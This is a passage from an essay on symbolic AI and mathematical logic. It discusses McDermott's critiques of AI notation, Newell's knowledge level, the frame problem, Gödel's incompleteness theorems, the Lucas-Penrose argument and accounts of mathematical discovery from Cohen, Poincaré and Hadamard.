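The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. In *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!* (1978), the AI researcher Drew McDermott tried to express the idea that nothing moves unless somebody moves it. The notation he was examining could state that an object has been in a place at some time, and that somebody has transferred it to a place at some time. The obvious rule is that if an object has been in one place and nobody has ever transferred it to another, then it has never been in that other place.

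Suppose a box starts in the kitchen and somebody carries it to the hall. The box has been in the hall, and nobody transferred it to the kitchen, so the rule implies that it has never been in the kitchen. This conclusion is false, and the rule produces it because the notation cannot express which event came first. A program that followed the rule perfectly would still reach it. McDermott found the error by asking what the expressions meant.

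Even when both conditions hold, they only prevent the system from deriving falsehoods, so they would not have helped Wang's program choose theorems worth proving. Haugeland recognized that intelligent behaviour has to make sense as well as preserve truth, and the standards for making sense are much harder to write as rules.

### Researchers who wanted symbols to have meanings

AI researchers gave their symbols English names, which could make a program look as if it understood more than it did. McDermott attacked this habit, which he called the "wishful mnemonic," in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). It was one of three mistakes by AI researchers that the paper concentrated on, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. A programmer who names the main part of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program is supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling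 it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood. He thought the General Problem Solver should have been called the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher.

Renaming Green to G17 in the blocks puzzle would do no harm, since the program would still make the same five steps. But renaming UNDERSTAND shows that only the name supported a claim about the program's abilities.

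Two years later, in the paper about moving objects, McDermott argued that designers should not leave the symbols in their programs meaningless, but should specify what every expression denotes and when every sentence is true. He thought MYCIN's rules came fairly close to this standard. He praised the AMORD system as mostly well disciplined, but found a weak point in its symbol SHOW, which seemed to mean that the system was interested in something.

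To show the danger, McDermott imagined an insurance company with a rule to cancel John Doe's policy if anyone is interested in his health. An employee then asks whose health is bad. AMORD stores this question as SHOW followed by a pattern with a blank for the name. John Doe's name fits the blank, so the program applies the rule and cancels his policy, although nobody had asked about him. McDermott called this unsound as well as unfair.

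This fault does come from treating symbols as mere shapes. Nobody had decided whether a SHOW expression with a blank referred to everyone, to someone in particular, or to whoever the search turned up, so nobody could judge whether the rule was correct. More facts about insurance or a faster computer would not have helped.

Patrick Hayes had made the general case in *In Defence of Logic* (1977). He defended logic mainly because it has a semantics, an exact account of how expressions relate to the world, while many critics thought of it as a particular notation or a particular way of proving theorems by machine. He complained that rival notations often looked meaningful only because they contained English words. Newell reports that Hayes took a diagram from Roger Schank's work on language, called it "pretend-it's-English," and argued that there was no effective way to know its meaning. Newell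 disagreed about that example because he thought Schank's diagrams rested on a simple but useful account of how actions cause changes in the world.

Some people objected that nobody has a theory of truth in their head. McDermott replied that the theory was for researchers analysing programs, and that even its wildest supporters did not want to put it inside a robot. He and Hayes thus rejected the idea that the symbols are meaningless, but accepted that a machine handles them by their shape.

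### Knowledge and the symbols that carry it

Newell made a similar separation from the other side of the field. Computer scientists describe the same machine at several levels, such as electrical circuits, logic circuits and programs. In his address he proposed another, the knowledge level, above the level of symbols. At this level a system has only goals, knowledge and possible actions, and it follows what Newell called the principle of rationality, selecting an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals.

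A program's behavior can be explained by what it knows, without mentioning symbols. For example, someone might explain that a chess program failed to avoid a draw because it did not know the rule about repeated positions. This explanation is about content, since the program would have counted as knowing the rule whether it stored it in a table, a formula or a procedure. Newell summarized the relation between knowledge and representation in the slogan "representation equals knowledge plus access." Two programs can contain the same knowledge while one of them takes far longer to get at it.

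Newell's knowledge level differs greatly from a game of meaningless tokens, because it requires us to ask what a program's symbols are about. Newell admitted that it was only an approximation. A perfectly rational agent would know every consequence of what it knows, but real programs don't have time to work them all out. *Towards the knowledge level in Soar*, by Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, later examined how a system's design affects its use of knowledge.

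Newell concluded that logic is the right tool for working out what knowledge a program contains, but often the wrong language for the program to reason in. He once put this to McCarthy in public, and McCarthy "denied it flat out." Moore accepted the first point but disputed the second, arguing that logic is indispensable when information is incomplete, as with the unknown colour of block B. A doctor may not need to decide between two diagnoses if the same treatment works for both, but as far as Moore knew, no medical expert system in 1982 could reason this way unless its designers had foreseen the particular case, because these systems contained too little formal logic.

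### Missing knowledge and the frame problem

McCarthy described a more dangerous weakness of MYCIN in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of cholera long before then. The program had no concept of death or of events over time. McCarthy expected a doctor to know that the diarrhoea also needed treatment, so MYCIN was useful only to people who had the common sense it lacked.

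This failure came from missing knowledge. MYCIN handled its symbols correctly, and somebody could have added a rule about replacing lost fluids. But specialists rarely think to write down what everyone knows, and there is a great deal of it. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project to record such knowledge by hand in a logical language, for example that people have to be alive to buy things. In 2023 Lenat and Gary Marcus estimated that Cyc contained tens of millions of statements. Cyc is the most thorough test of the view that symbolic programs mainly lacked facts. The project collected an enormous number of facts but did not produce a program with a person's general common sense.

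The frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969, is one reason why more facts may not be enough. They were trying to prove that one person could telephone another by looking up the number and dialling it. They had to add an assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, because nothing in the logic ruled out the telephone disappearing.

The number of such assumptions grows quickly. Suppose a robot can move and paint blocks. Its designer can easily state that moving block B to the table puts B on the table. But to deduce that B is still green afterwards, the robot also needs a statement that moving a block does not change its colour. It needs another statement that painting a block does not move it. With n actions and m properties, the designer may need almost n × m statements about what does not change, or close to a thousand for 20 actions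 and 50 properties.

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson avoided this in STRIPS, a 1971 planning program for the robot Shakey. They gave each action a list of the facts it makes true and a list of those it makes false, and STRIPS left all other facts unchanged. This works as long as the lists are complete. If the lists for moving a table include only the change in the table's position, the program will still record a lamp on the table as being in its old place.

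Other researchers tried to build the assumption into logic, as a rule that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. Steve Hanks and McDermott found a simple case in which this failed. Somebody loads a gun, waits, then aims it at Fred and pulls the trigger. We expect the gun to stay loaded during the wait and Fred to die. But the formulas also allow a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Each story breaks the rule once, with a change in either Fred or the gun, so the logic gives no reason to prefer the first.

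McCarthy answered in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) that his group had already produced two new systems that solved the problem of Fred's death by giving suitable priority to earlier events. In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a way to avoid writing a thousand statements. His method needs only one for each property. For example, a block is green after an action if the action painted it green, or if it was green before and the action did not paint it another colour. The designer still has to know every action that can affect a block's colour.

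The technical frame problem therefore has good solutions for small, well-described worlds. The problem does follow from the syntactic view in one respect, because a program that has only marks and rules can use only what someone has put into them, whereas people know without being told that lifting a block doesn't change its colour. Many philosophers worry more about the wider problem of how a system with millions of facts can pick out the ones that matter at a given moment. Adding facts makes this harder, because there are more to choose from.

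### McDermott's change of mind

Reichgelt (1987) lists McDermott among the "logicists," who wanted to write down common-sense knowledge in logic before thinking about programs. In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), McDermott gave up on that plan. He argued that it makes sense only if a significant part of thinking is deduction, and that most thinking is not. Someone who sees an empty soda cup and concludes that somebody drank the soda is making a reasonable guess, not a deduction, since the soda might have gone down the sink. McDermott also thought that nobody can decide what knowledge to write down without some idea of the process that will use it.

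McDermott's argument is strong against deduction as a general theory of thought, but it does little to settle whether machines can reason by the shape of symbols. MYCIN drew its conclusions about bacteria by matching symbols, even though those conclusions did not follow deductively. To refute the claim that machines can reason this way, a critic would have to show that no mechanical process on symbols could make good guesses, which McDermott did not try to do.

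The replies differed mainly over how much of the logicist plan to keep. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had not gone far enough, and compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus but does not want to believe it. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed that most reasoning is not deductive. He treated drawing a conclusion as an action that uses time and should be worth doing. Two agents with the same beliefs might be "either intelligent or stupid," depending on what they want, because beliefs alone do not determine which of their countless consequences are worth working out. But he still wanted researchers to specify a program formally, including its preferences and plans, before writing it.

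McCarthy conceded that the inference about the soda cup involves more than deduction, but insisted that deduction is an essential part of it. He accepted ordinary words as names for technical terms, as long as nobody later relied on their everyday associations without adding those associations to the axioms. This position also answers McDermott's 1976 paper.

Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, credited the logicists with emphasizing the content of thought and the concepts a system needs to express it, an emphasis that critics of meaningless tokens often overlook. He thought they then lost sight of content by trying to describe knowledge independently of its use, which led them to concentrate on purely formal questions about deduction.

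McCarthy called logic "the only game in town." He wrote that to beat the logicists, somebody would have to find a much better method that was not "just logic in disguise." He was willing to bet that anyone who devised a language for general common-sense knowledge would end up reintroducing most of logic. The bet was about languages in which people write knowledge down, so neural networks, which get much of their knowledge from examples, do not settle it.

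## What the theorems of mathematical logic show

McCarthy and McDermott disagreed about how much of thinking is deduction, but logicians had already proved precise theorems, between 1915 and 1936, about what rules for the shapes of symbols can and cannot do. None of these theorems undermines the checking claim, and the most famous of them depends on it. People have also used the theorems to argue about how minds reason and whether mathematics has meaning, but these arguments usually add unproved assumptions.

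### Rules and truth in first-order logic

Most of the theorems concern first-order logic, which adds "for all x" and "for some x" to the connectives in *Principia*'s early theorems. The x stands for an individual thing, such as a number or a block, not a collection. Moore's puzzle about the green block was a problem in first-order logic.

A conclusion follows from some premises if it is true under every interpretation that makes the premises true. There are infinitely many interpretations, some with infinitely many objects, so nobody can go through them all as in a truth table. Two theorems make this unnecessary:

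- **Soundness.** If the rules derive a conclusion from some premises, the conclusion follows from them.
- **Completeness.** If a conclusion follows from some premises, the rules derive it.

To prove soundness, a logician checks that each rule preserves truth. Completeness is harder to prove. Kurt Gödel did so in his 1929 dissertation, published in 1930, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*. The usual modern proof shows that for any set of sentences that does not lead to a contradiction, one can use the symbols themselves as objects to construct an interpretation that makes every sentence true. If the rules cannot derive C from the premises, then the premises and ~C together do not lead to a contradiction, so some interpretation makes the premises true and C false. C therefore does not follow from the premises.

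Completeness is the best mathematical support for the syntactic view. Soundness guarantees that a machine following the rules never derives a falsehood from truths, and completeness guarantees that the rules can prove everything that follows from the premises. A machine could list every possible proof in order, as in the British Museum algorithm, and eventually reach a proof of any given consequence. This supports the reasoning claim in principle, but it gives no reason to think the machine would finish in a useful time or choose a consequence worth proving. Completeness does not support the no-meaning claim, because the theorem is about the relation between marks and truth.

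In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every first-order formula, whether it is a theorem. In modern terms, such a procedure could also predict whether any given computer program will ever stop. But no program can do this in every case, because someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever.

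Checking a proof is still mechanical, and listing proofs still reaches every theorem. But if a formula is not a theorem, the list may go on forever, and there is no general way to find out that no proof exists. Wang's theorems avoided this problem because they all belonged to areas that have a decision procedure. The result rules out a perfect method for deciding what is provable. Nobody has shown that people have such a method, and unless they do, the result does not count against the view that they reason by shape.

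### Interpretations that nobody intended

Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem discovered that first-order axioms cannot fix the size of an infinite model. If a theory with an ordinary vocabulary has an infinite model, it also has one whose objects we could number 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. Skolem pointed out in 1922 that this applies to set theory, although its axioms imply that some sets have too many members to number in this way. There is no contradiction, because in the small model this means only that the model contains no numbering of the set, although one exists outside it.

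Arithmetic has unintended models too. The standard first-order system, Peano arithmetic, has axioms for zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, describes a simple way to find an unintended model of it. We add a new name, c, and the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction would be finite, so it could use only finitely many of these axioms. But we can satisfy any finite number of them by letting c be a large enough ordinary number. So no contradiction can be proved, and by the completeness theorem the whole collection has a model. In that model, c is larger than every ordinary number.

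So the axioms of Peano arithmetic do not guarantee that its symbols stand for the ordinary numbers. This is a problem for Hilbert's idea that axioms define the concepts in them, at least when the axioms are first-order. It does not follow that the symbols stand for nothing. We can call the strange model strange only because we have some grasp of the ordinary one, though philosophers disagree about where that grasp comes from.

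### How Gödel's incompleteness proof works

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, concerns whether a system can settle every sentence in its own language. With a later improvement by J. Barkley Rosser, it applies to any formal system that meets three conditions:

- The system is consistent.
- A mechanical procedure can recognize its axioms and check its proofs.
- It includes a little arithmetic. The seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic, which cover adding one, addition and multiplication but not induction, are enough.

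Every consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has a sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. Some useful theories that don't meet these conditions do settle every sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives as examples arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, Euclidean geometry, and the first-order theory of the real numbers.

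The proof turns statements about symbols into statements about numbers. Suppose we give the symbol 0 the number 1 and the symbol = the number 2. We can then code the expression 0 = 0 as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, which is 90. Each number breaks down into primes in only one way, so we can recover the expression from 90. A similar method gives a whole proof a code number.

Checking a proof is mechanical, so "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" is a relation that the system can express and verify in each particular case. Gödel then constructed a sentence, usually called G, for which the system proves the following equivalence:

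G if and only if no number is the code of a proof of G.

Suppose the system proves G. Then some number is the code of that proof, and the system can prove this. It can therefore prove that G has a proof, which is equivalent to ~G. A system that proves both G and ~G is inconsistent, so a consistent system does not prove G.

Now suppose the system proves ~G. It then proves that some number is the code of a proof of G. But G has no proof, so the system also proves that 0 is not such a code, that 1 is not, and so on for each number. This is not quite a contradiction, so Gödel had to assume that the system never proves such a combination of statements. In 1936 Rosser found a more complicated sentence for which ordinary consistency is enough.

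The incompleteness theorem does not conflict with the completeness theorem. G is false in some nonstandard models of Peano arithmetic, where an object larger than every ordinary number satisfies the formula for being the code of a proof of G. G therefore does not follow from the axioms, and the completeness theorem guarantees proofs only of sentences that do.

Gödel's incompleteness proof also relies on the claim that a mechanical procedure can check proofs. Without such a procedure, he could not have turned "is a proof of" into arithmetic in this way. The theorem limits what one set of rules can prove, but we can still check the proofs those rules do allow.

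G has no interest apart from this proof, but mathematicians have found more natural examples. Take a number, write it in powers of 2, and write the exponents in powers of 2 as well. Replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. Then do the same with powers of 3, replacing every 3 with 4, and so on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence that starts from 4 also reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than a hundred million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this.

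Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency. Most logicians think this result defeated Hilbert's plan. Artemov accepts the theorem but argues that this sentence is stronger than what Hilbert meant, because "for all x" also covers the strange numbers in unintended models. Artemov instead gives a procedure that takes any ordinary number and produces a proof, in Peano arithmetic, that the number is not the code of a contradiction. Peano arithmetic can also prove that the procedure always works. The dispute is over which statement should be called consistency.

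### Why truth is more than provability in one system

Incompleteness rules out the simplest way of replacing arithmetical truth with provability. If "true" meant "provable in Peano arithmetic," G ∨ ~G would be true, because the system proves it, but neither G nor ~G would be true. G is also equivalent to a statement about every number, and the system proves each case of that statement, for 0, 1, 2 and so on. All the cases would be true, but the general statement would not.

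Adding G as a new axiom makes G provable, but the enlarged system has a new unprovable sentence of the same kind. A sentence is unprovable only in a particular system, and another system can always prove it, so Gödel did not find a truth that nobody can ever prove.

Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth gives a second argument. No formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, Gödel's method would produce a sentence L that is true if and only if L is not true. But a formula of arithmetic does pick out the codes of the provable sentences of any given formal system. The true sentences of arithmetic therefore cannot be exactly the provable sentences of any formal system. Gödel discovered incompleteness through roughly this argument, then rewrote the proof without the concept of truth, which some philosophers around him in Vienna considered suspect.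 A richer formal language, such as that of set theory, can define arithmetical truth, but it cannot define truth for all of its own sentences.

A stronger logic does not solve the problem. In full second-order logic, variables can also range over all collections of individuals. Cheng (2026), in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, notes that the axioms of arithmetic written in this logic have essentially one model, a result that goes back to Richard Dedekind. A sentence of arithmetic therefore follows from them exactly when it is true of the ordinary numbers. If this logic had sound and complete rules that a machine could check, we could use them to derive every truth of arithmetic and no falsehoods. We would then have a consistent system that settled every arithmetical sentence. Gödel's theorem shows that no such system exists, so this logic cannot have such rules.

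Landsman and Singh discuss a different way to close the gap, the ω-rule, which lets us conclude that every number has a property once we have proved it for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Arithmetic with this rule proves G. But its proofs can have infinitely many premises, and nobody can check such a proof line by line. A consistent system whose proofs a machine can check cannot prove every truth of arithmetic.

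These theorems are a problem only for someone who wants one game to cover everything mathematicians mean by arithmetical truth. They don't refute a game formalist who never wanted provability to match truth, because a system that leaves some strings undecided is still a game.

### Lucas and Penrose on minds and machines

The philosopher John Lucas (1961) used Gödel's incompleteness theorem in *Minds, machines and Gödel* to argue that minds are not machines. He argued that a machine that does mathematics corresponds to a formal system, and that if this system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that it cannot prove but that we can see to be true. He concluded that no machine can do everything a mind can. The physicist Roger Penrose developed similar arguments in books published in 1989 and 1994. If Lucas and Penrose are right, the physical symbol system hypothesis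 is false, because human intelligence would depend on something that no symbol system has.

The difficulty is in the claim that we can see that the formula is true. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system itself can prove this conditional statement. A person therefore has an advantage over the machine only if they know that the machine's system is consistent. We have good reasons to believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But a system that reproduced everything a human mathematician would accept might be very complicated, and nobody has a reliable way to judge whether such a system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960.

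Even experts misjudge much smaller systems. Church suggested in a 1932 letter to Gödel that the incompleteness theorem would not apply to a system Church had designed. His students Stephen Kleene and Rosser later showed that the system was inconsistent.

In a 1996 talk quoted in Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge*, Lucas replied that anyone who claims to have a mechanical model of the mind must vouch for its consistency. If they cannot, the model "does not qualify as a plausible representation." If they can, we know that its Gödel sentence G is true, although the model cannot prove it.

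The standard in this reply is too high, because the mechanist might have good evidence that a model is consistent without having a proof. A machine could weigh the same evidence and come to believe G with the same confidence. The mechanist also doesn't need to offer a particular model. In 1967 Paul Benacerraf argued that a person could be a machine without being able to find out which one.

People also make mistakes and correct them. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022), Turing suggested giving up consistency as the obvious way to avoid the Gödel argument. The paper extends incompleteness to systems that can retract conclusions, considering only the sentences they eventually settle on. A system that corrects its mistakes therefore does not escape incompleteness altogether, but a machine and a person may be equally subject to it.

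Penrose tried to avoid the objection by assuming that human mathematical reasoning is sound. According to the 2022 paper, the philosopher Peter Koellner and others see problems in this version's logic that probably cannot be resolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that arguments of this type fail, although Lucas and Penrose both answered their critics.

Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or some problems about whole-number solutions of equations are absolutely unsolvable. He believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he accepted that his theorems alone do not prove it.

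### Incompleteness and the physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon asked only that an intelligent system match the scope of human action. They never claimed that it could prove every truth of arithmetic, and nobody has shown that people can settle every arithmetical question. A symbol system whose mathematics is incomplete may therefore be no more limited than a human mathematician.

Lucas also confuses the rules that run a machine with the rules of the mathematics it accepts. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* replies to Penrose that the physical operations behind a belief "need have no resemblance" to a formal proof of it. Stefferud's version of the Logic Theorist, for example, followed its instructions exactly while making unsound inferences. A program that manipulates symbols by strict rules can likewise guess, rely on evidence, revise its conclusions,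 and accept a sentence it cannot prove.

This defence shows only that the incompleteness theorem is unsuited to refuting the hypothesis. The theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, while the hypothesis is about the means of acting intelligently. The defence provides no evidence that the hypothesis is true.

### Truth as correct play

Landsman and Singh give the strongest recent defence of a game-like view of mathematics. They agree with Frege that a chess position is neither true nor false, but the claim that a position is legal (reachable by permitted moves) is true or false. They argue that truth in mathematics likewise resides "not in theorems but in claims that some sentence is a theorem" of a particular system. On this view, it is true that Peano arithmetic proves 7 + 5 = 12, but the equation itself is neither true nor false.

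Landsman and Singh compare 7 + 5 = 12, which we use to count apples, to a yardstick. If we add five apples to seven and count eleven, we conclude that somebody miscounted or an apple rolled away, rather than revise the sum. They also think that calling mathematics a game is too simple. They describe it as a family of rule-governed practices that grows from several rival foundations, with applied mathematics as a practice of its own. Following Wittgenstein, they hold that signs get their meaning from their use, so signs are meaningful even though they do not refer to mathematical objects.

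Landsman and Singh's account handles incompleteness well. Peano arithmetic proves G ∨ ~G, but it proves neither G nor ~G. These are separate claims about what the system proves, so they do not conflict. When a logician calls G true, Landsman and Singh take the logician to be stating a theorem of a stronger system, such as set theory, and therefore making a move in another game.

Landsman and Singh also argue that incompleteness cannot show that arithmetical sentences are true or false independently of any system. They are right that the argument would be circular, because calling G true in this absolute sense already assumes that such sentences have absolute truth values. They support their own view with an argument from the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that we can be given a model of arithmetic only through a description. They conclude that if no set of axioms and rules describes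 the ordinary numbers completely, we cannot claim that those numbers exist in some absolute sense.

Cheng quotes Koellner's realist answer, which is that our conception of the natural numbers is so clear that treating rival versions of first-order arithmetic as equally legitimate is "simply untenable." This alone will not persuade anyone who doubts that the conception is so clear.

A better reply starts from a system that Cheng discusses, which adds to Peano arithmetic an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, the new system is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. A realist will say that the new axiom is false, because Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction. For Landsman and Singh, the axiom is neither true nor false. But they also hold that whether a system proves a given sentence "is a matter of fact, whether or not it is known," and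 call this their "only compromise towards realism."

The compromise is larger than it looks. If it is a matter of fact whether Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1, then it is also a matter of fact whether the odd system's extra axiom is correct. Whether an equation has a whole-number solution is a matter of fact too. If it has one, Robinson arithmetic can prove this by calculation, so the equation has a solution exactly when Robinson arithmetic proves that it does. Even G is equivalent to the claim that Peano arithmetic does not prove G, which Landsman and Singh accept as a fact if Peano arithmetic is consistent. They can deny only that the formula G states this fact.

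But then they have to explain why proofs predict such facts so well. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) illustrates the problem with an imaginary formalist called Stefan, who can check any proof but thinks theorems are meaningless. Suppose a computer searches for positive whole numbers a and b such that a² = 2b². Other mathematicians know it will never find any, because they have proved that the square root of 2 is irrational. Stefan can only observe that such searches have always failed. The paper calls the success of these predictions the "unreasonable soundness" of mathematics.

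Landsman and Singh are in a better position than Stefan because they allow signs to have a use, and predicting what computers will do could be part of that use. But this does not explain why the predictions are correct. The realist can explain that, since the theorem is true of the numbers the computer searches. The realist therefore has the better case for statements that a finite search could confirm or refute.

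That case does not extend to all of mathematics. No finite search could confirm or refute the statement that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, so facts about what computers will find do not settle whether every such statement is either true or false. *Satisfaction is not absolute* (2013) describes a range of opinions on this question. The logician Solomon Feferman was committed to the natural numbers but doubted that every question about infinite sets has a definite answer, while Joel David Hamkins allows rival truths even in arithmetic.

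Cheng thinks Koellner's confidence should vary from one sentence to another. There are strong reasons to accept that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the logician Harvey Friedman has found statements of arithmetic that mathematicians can prove only by assuming that certain enormous infinite sets exist. A clear idea of 0, 1, 2 and so on is not enough for us to decide whether to accept or reject those statements.

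## How mathematicians say they reason, and studies of them at work

The continuum hypothesis is the best-known question that the usual axioms of set theory leave open. Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, showed that there are more sets of whole numbers than whole numbers, although both collections are infinite. He conjectured that no infinite size lies between the two. Gödel found in 1937 that the axioms, if consistent, cannot refute this conjecture. In 1963 Paul Cohen, who had mostly worked outside logic, showed that they cannot prove it either. Critics of the claim that logic is a game of meaningless tokens often quote Cohen's account of that work.

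### How Cohen found his proof

Cohen (2002), in *The Discovery of Forcing*, recalled trying to show that the continuum hypothesis has no proof by studying proofs as strings of symbols. He hoped to show that anyone with a proof of the hypothesis could turn it into a shorter one. Since every proof has finitely many lines, this would mean that no proof exists. He never found a way to carry out the argument, and felt caught in the same circle as Hilbert's proof theory.

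He made progress when he stopped thinking about proofs and started thinking about sets, using a formula to build each one from sets he already had. He then read Gödel's work on the hypothesis and found the same idea there.

This change of subject helped because the rules of logic are sound, so anything provable from the axioms is true in every model of them. If the continuum hypothesis is false in some model of the axioms, then it can't be proved from them. Cohen could therefore rule out infinitely many possible proofs without examining any of them.

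To build such a model, Cohen started from one whose objects we could number 1, 2, 3 and so on, a kind that Löwenheim and Skolem had studied. He wanted to add a new set of whole numbers, which he called a, but with some choices of a the enlarged model would no longer satisfy the axioms. For example, a set of whole numbers can encode an ordering longer than any in the model, and the axioms would then require objects that the enlarged model lacks. Cohen needed a set with no special properties, which he called generic.

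His method, forcing, decides what is true of a from very little information. A condition is a finite list such as "4 is in a, 5 is not in a." Two rules extend this to more complicated statements:

- A condition forces "some x has property A" if it forces the statement that a particular x has the property.
- A condition forces "every x has property A" if no longer condition forces a counterexample.

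Cohen proved that we can always lengthen a condition until it forces a given statement or its denial. Because the original model is countable, we can go through all the statements in turn and lengthen the condition each time. This eventually settles whether each whole number is in the set a. A statement is then true in the enlarged model exactly when one of these conditions forces it.

For example, we can make sure a is not the set of even numbers. The condition "4 is in a, 5 is not in a" still fits the even numbers and leaves 8 open. Since 8 is even, we add "8 is not in a," and the two sets now differ. We can do the same for any set in the original model, so a is new. To make the continuum hypothesis false, Cohen added enough new sets to leave an infinite size in between. He then had to check that the old infinite sizes were still different in the new model, a problem he had not expected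 and which made him uneasy.

Logicians can also state the result without models. A standard version of forcing gives a mechanical way to turn any contradiction derived from the axioms and the denial of the hypothesis into one derived from the axioms alone. This transformation of proofs is somewhat like the one Cohen first looked for, but he reached his result by thinking about sets.

### What Cohen was answering

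Santoro and colleagues quote Newell and Simon's sentence about meaningless tokens, ask whether people really reason that way, and write that Cohen "responded directly." But Cohen was not responding directly to Newell and Simon, whom he never mentions in *The Discovery of Forcing*, a talk he gave at a conference on algebra. His closing pages discuss whether the continuum hypothesis is true and describe his meetings with Gödel. His four references are to Gödel, two papers by Skolem, and an anthology of writings on logic. If he was answering anyone, it was the mathematicians who had argued over foundations in the early twentieth century, in what he called a kind of "religious debate."

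Santoro and colleagues also join two of Cohen's remarks in reverse order. In the later one, he wrote that he never managed "to successfully analyze proofs as a combinatorial 'game' played with symbols on paper." They leave out the preceding words, "In my own work on CH" (the continuum hypothesis). With those words restored, the remark is about a failed method for studying all the possible proofs of one statement. Someone could fail at that and still find their own proofs by manipulating symbols.

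The earlier remark is much better evidence about reasoning. Cohen had just listed the symbols of set theory and explained that all mathematics can be reduced to "a machine language" with rules so precise that a machine can verify proofs. He then admitted that to think productively, one must "essentially forget" this and use every intuitive and informal method available, checking for errors at the very end. So Cohen accepted that proofs can be checked in the formal language but denied that mathematicians reason in it. In 2020 Jesse Han and Floris van Doorn published a version of his theorem that a proof assistant had checked.

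Cohen was recalling events from almost forty years earlier and admitted that he no longer remembered their exact order. But he had described the work in similar terms before. Dickman (2013), in *Mathematical Creativity, Cohen Forcing, and Evolving Systems*, quotes a 1985 interview in which Cohen said that the hypothesis was not an enormously involved combinatorial problem but "a philosophical idea." Dickman also quotes a 2006 speech in which Cohen said that he thought hard about mathematics while driving to the Grand Canyon and that the idea became clearer on that trip. In May 1963 Cohen sent his manuscript to Gödel and asked for his "stamp of approval." Cohen did not get the idea from a formal derivation or rely on one to check it.

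### Poincaré and Hadamard on discovery

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had separated discovery from checking in a similar way. In 1908 he imagined a machine that takes in assumptions and delivers theorems, like the legendary Chicago machine in which live pigs "come out transformed into hams and sausages." In the same passage, reproduced by Today in Science History, he writes that to prove a theorem it is "neither necessary nor even advantageous to know what it means." Poincaré was drawing out, with some irony, the consequences of Hilbert's geometry, in which points and lines are any things that satisfy the axioms. He was not endorsing the game view. He did not blame Hilbert for working this way, given Hilbert's purpose, but he did not think it captured what mathematicians do.

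In *The Value of Science* (1905), Poincaré compared someone who follows a proof only as a logician to a chess spectator who knows only how the pieces move. The spectator can recognize that each move is legal, but does not understand the game, because that requires knowing why the player chose one legal move and not another.

This comparison counts against the claim about how mathematicians reason, but not against the claim that the tokens are meaningless. Chess is still a game even though players think about threats and weak squares, which aren't in the rules. A game formalist can likewise accept that mathematicians think about far more than rules.

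In MacTutor's *Poincaré on intuition in mathematics*, Poincaré also divides mathematicians into those guided by logic and those guided by intuition, who make quick but sometimes precarious conquests "like bold cavalrymen of the advance guard." He believed people were born as one type or the other and stayed that way whatever subject they worked on. If such types exist, even a famous mathematician's description of their own thinking may not hold for others.

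Henri Poincaré gave his most famous testimony in a lecture to the Psychological Society in Paris. He had put aside his work on a family of functions to go on a geological excursion. As he stepped onto a bus, he suddenly saw that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once, but had no time to verify the idea until he got home.

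The lecture inspired another French mathematician, Jacques Hadamard, to investigate the subject. He gave a course on it in New York in 1943 and published *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* in 1945. He asked mathematicians in America what went on in their minds as they worked, including whether they thought in words, algebraic signs or images.

Hadamard described his own images for Euclid's proof that there is always another prime. To find a prime larger than 11, we multiply the primes up to 11 and add 1:

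2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 + 1 = 2,311

Dividing 2,311 by 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11 leaves a remainder of 1, so 2,311 is either prime or divisible by a prime larger than 11. While following this argument, Hadamard saw the first primes as a confused mass, their product as a point far from it, and the next number as a second point just beyond the first. None of these images represents divisibility, so nobody could check a proof by inspecting them, but Hadamard thought they helped him keep the whole argument in mind at once.

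Hadamard reported that almost everyone he asked avoided words and precise signs and used vague images, mostly visual but sometimes involving movement. The most important exception was George Birkhoff, a leading American mathematician, who pictured algebraic symbols and worked with them in his mind. Hadamard did not publish a count of the replies or explain how he chose people, so his inquiry shows that mathematicians can work without formal symbols in mind but not how common this is.

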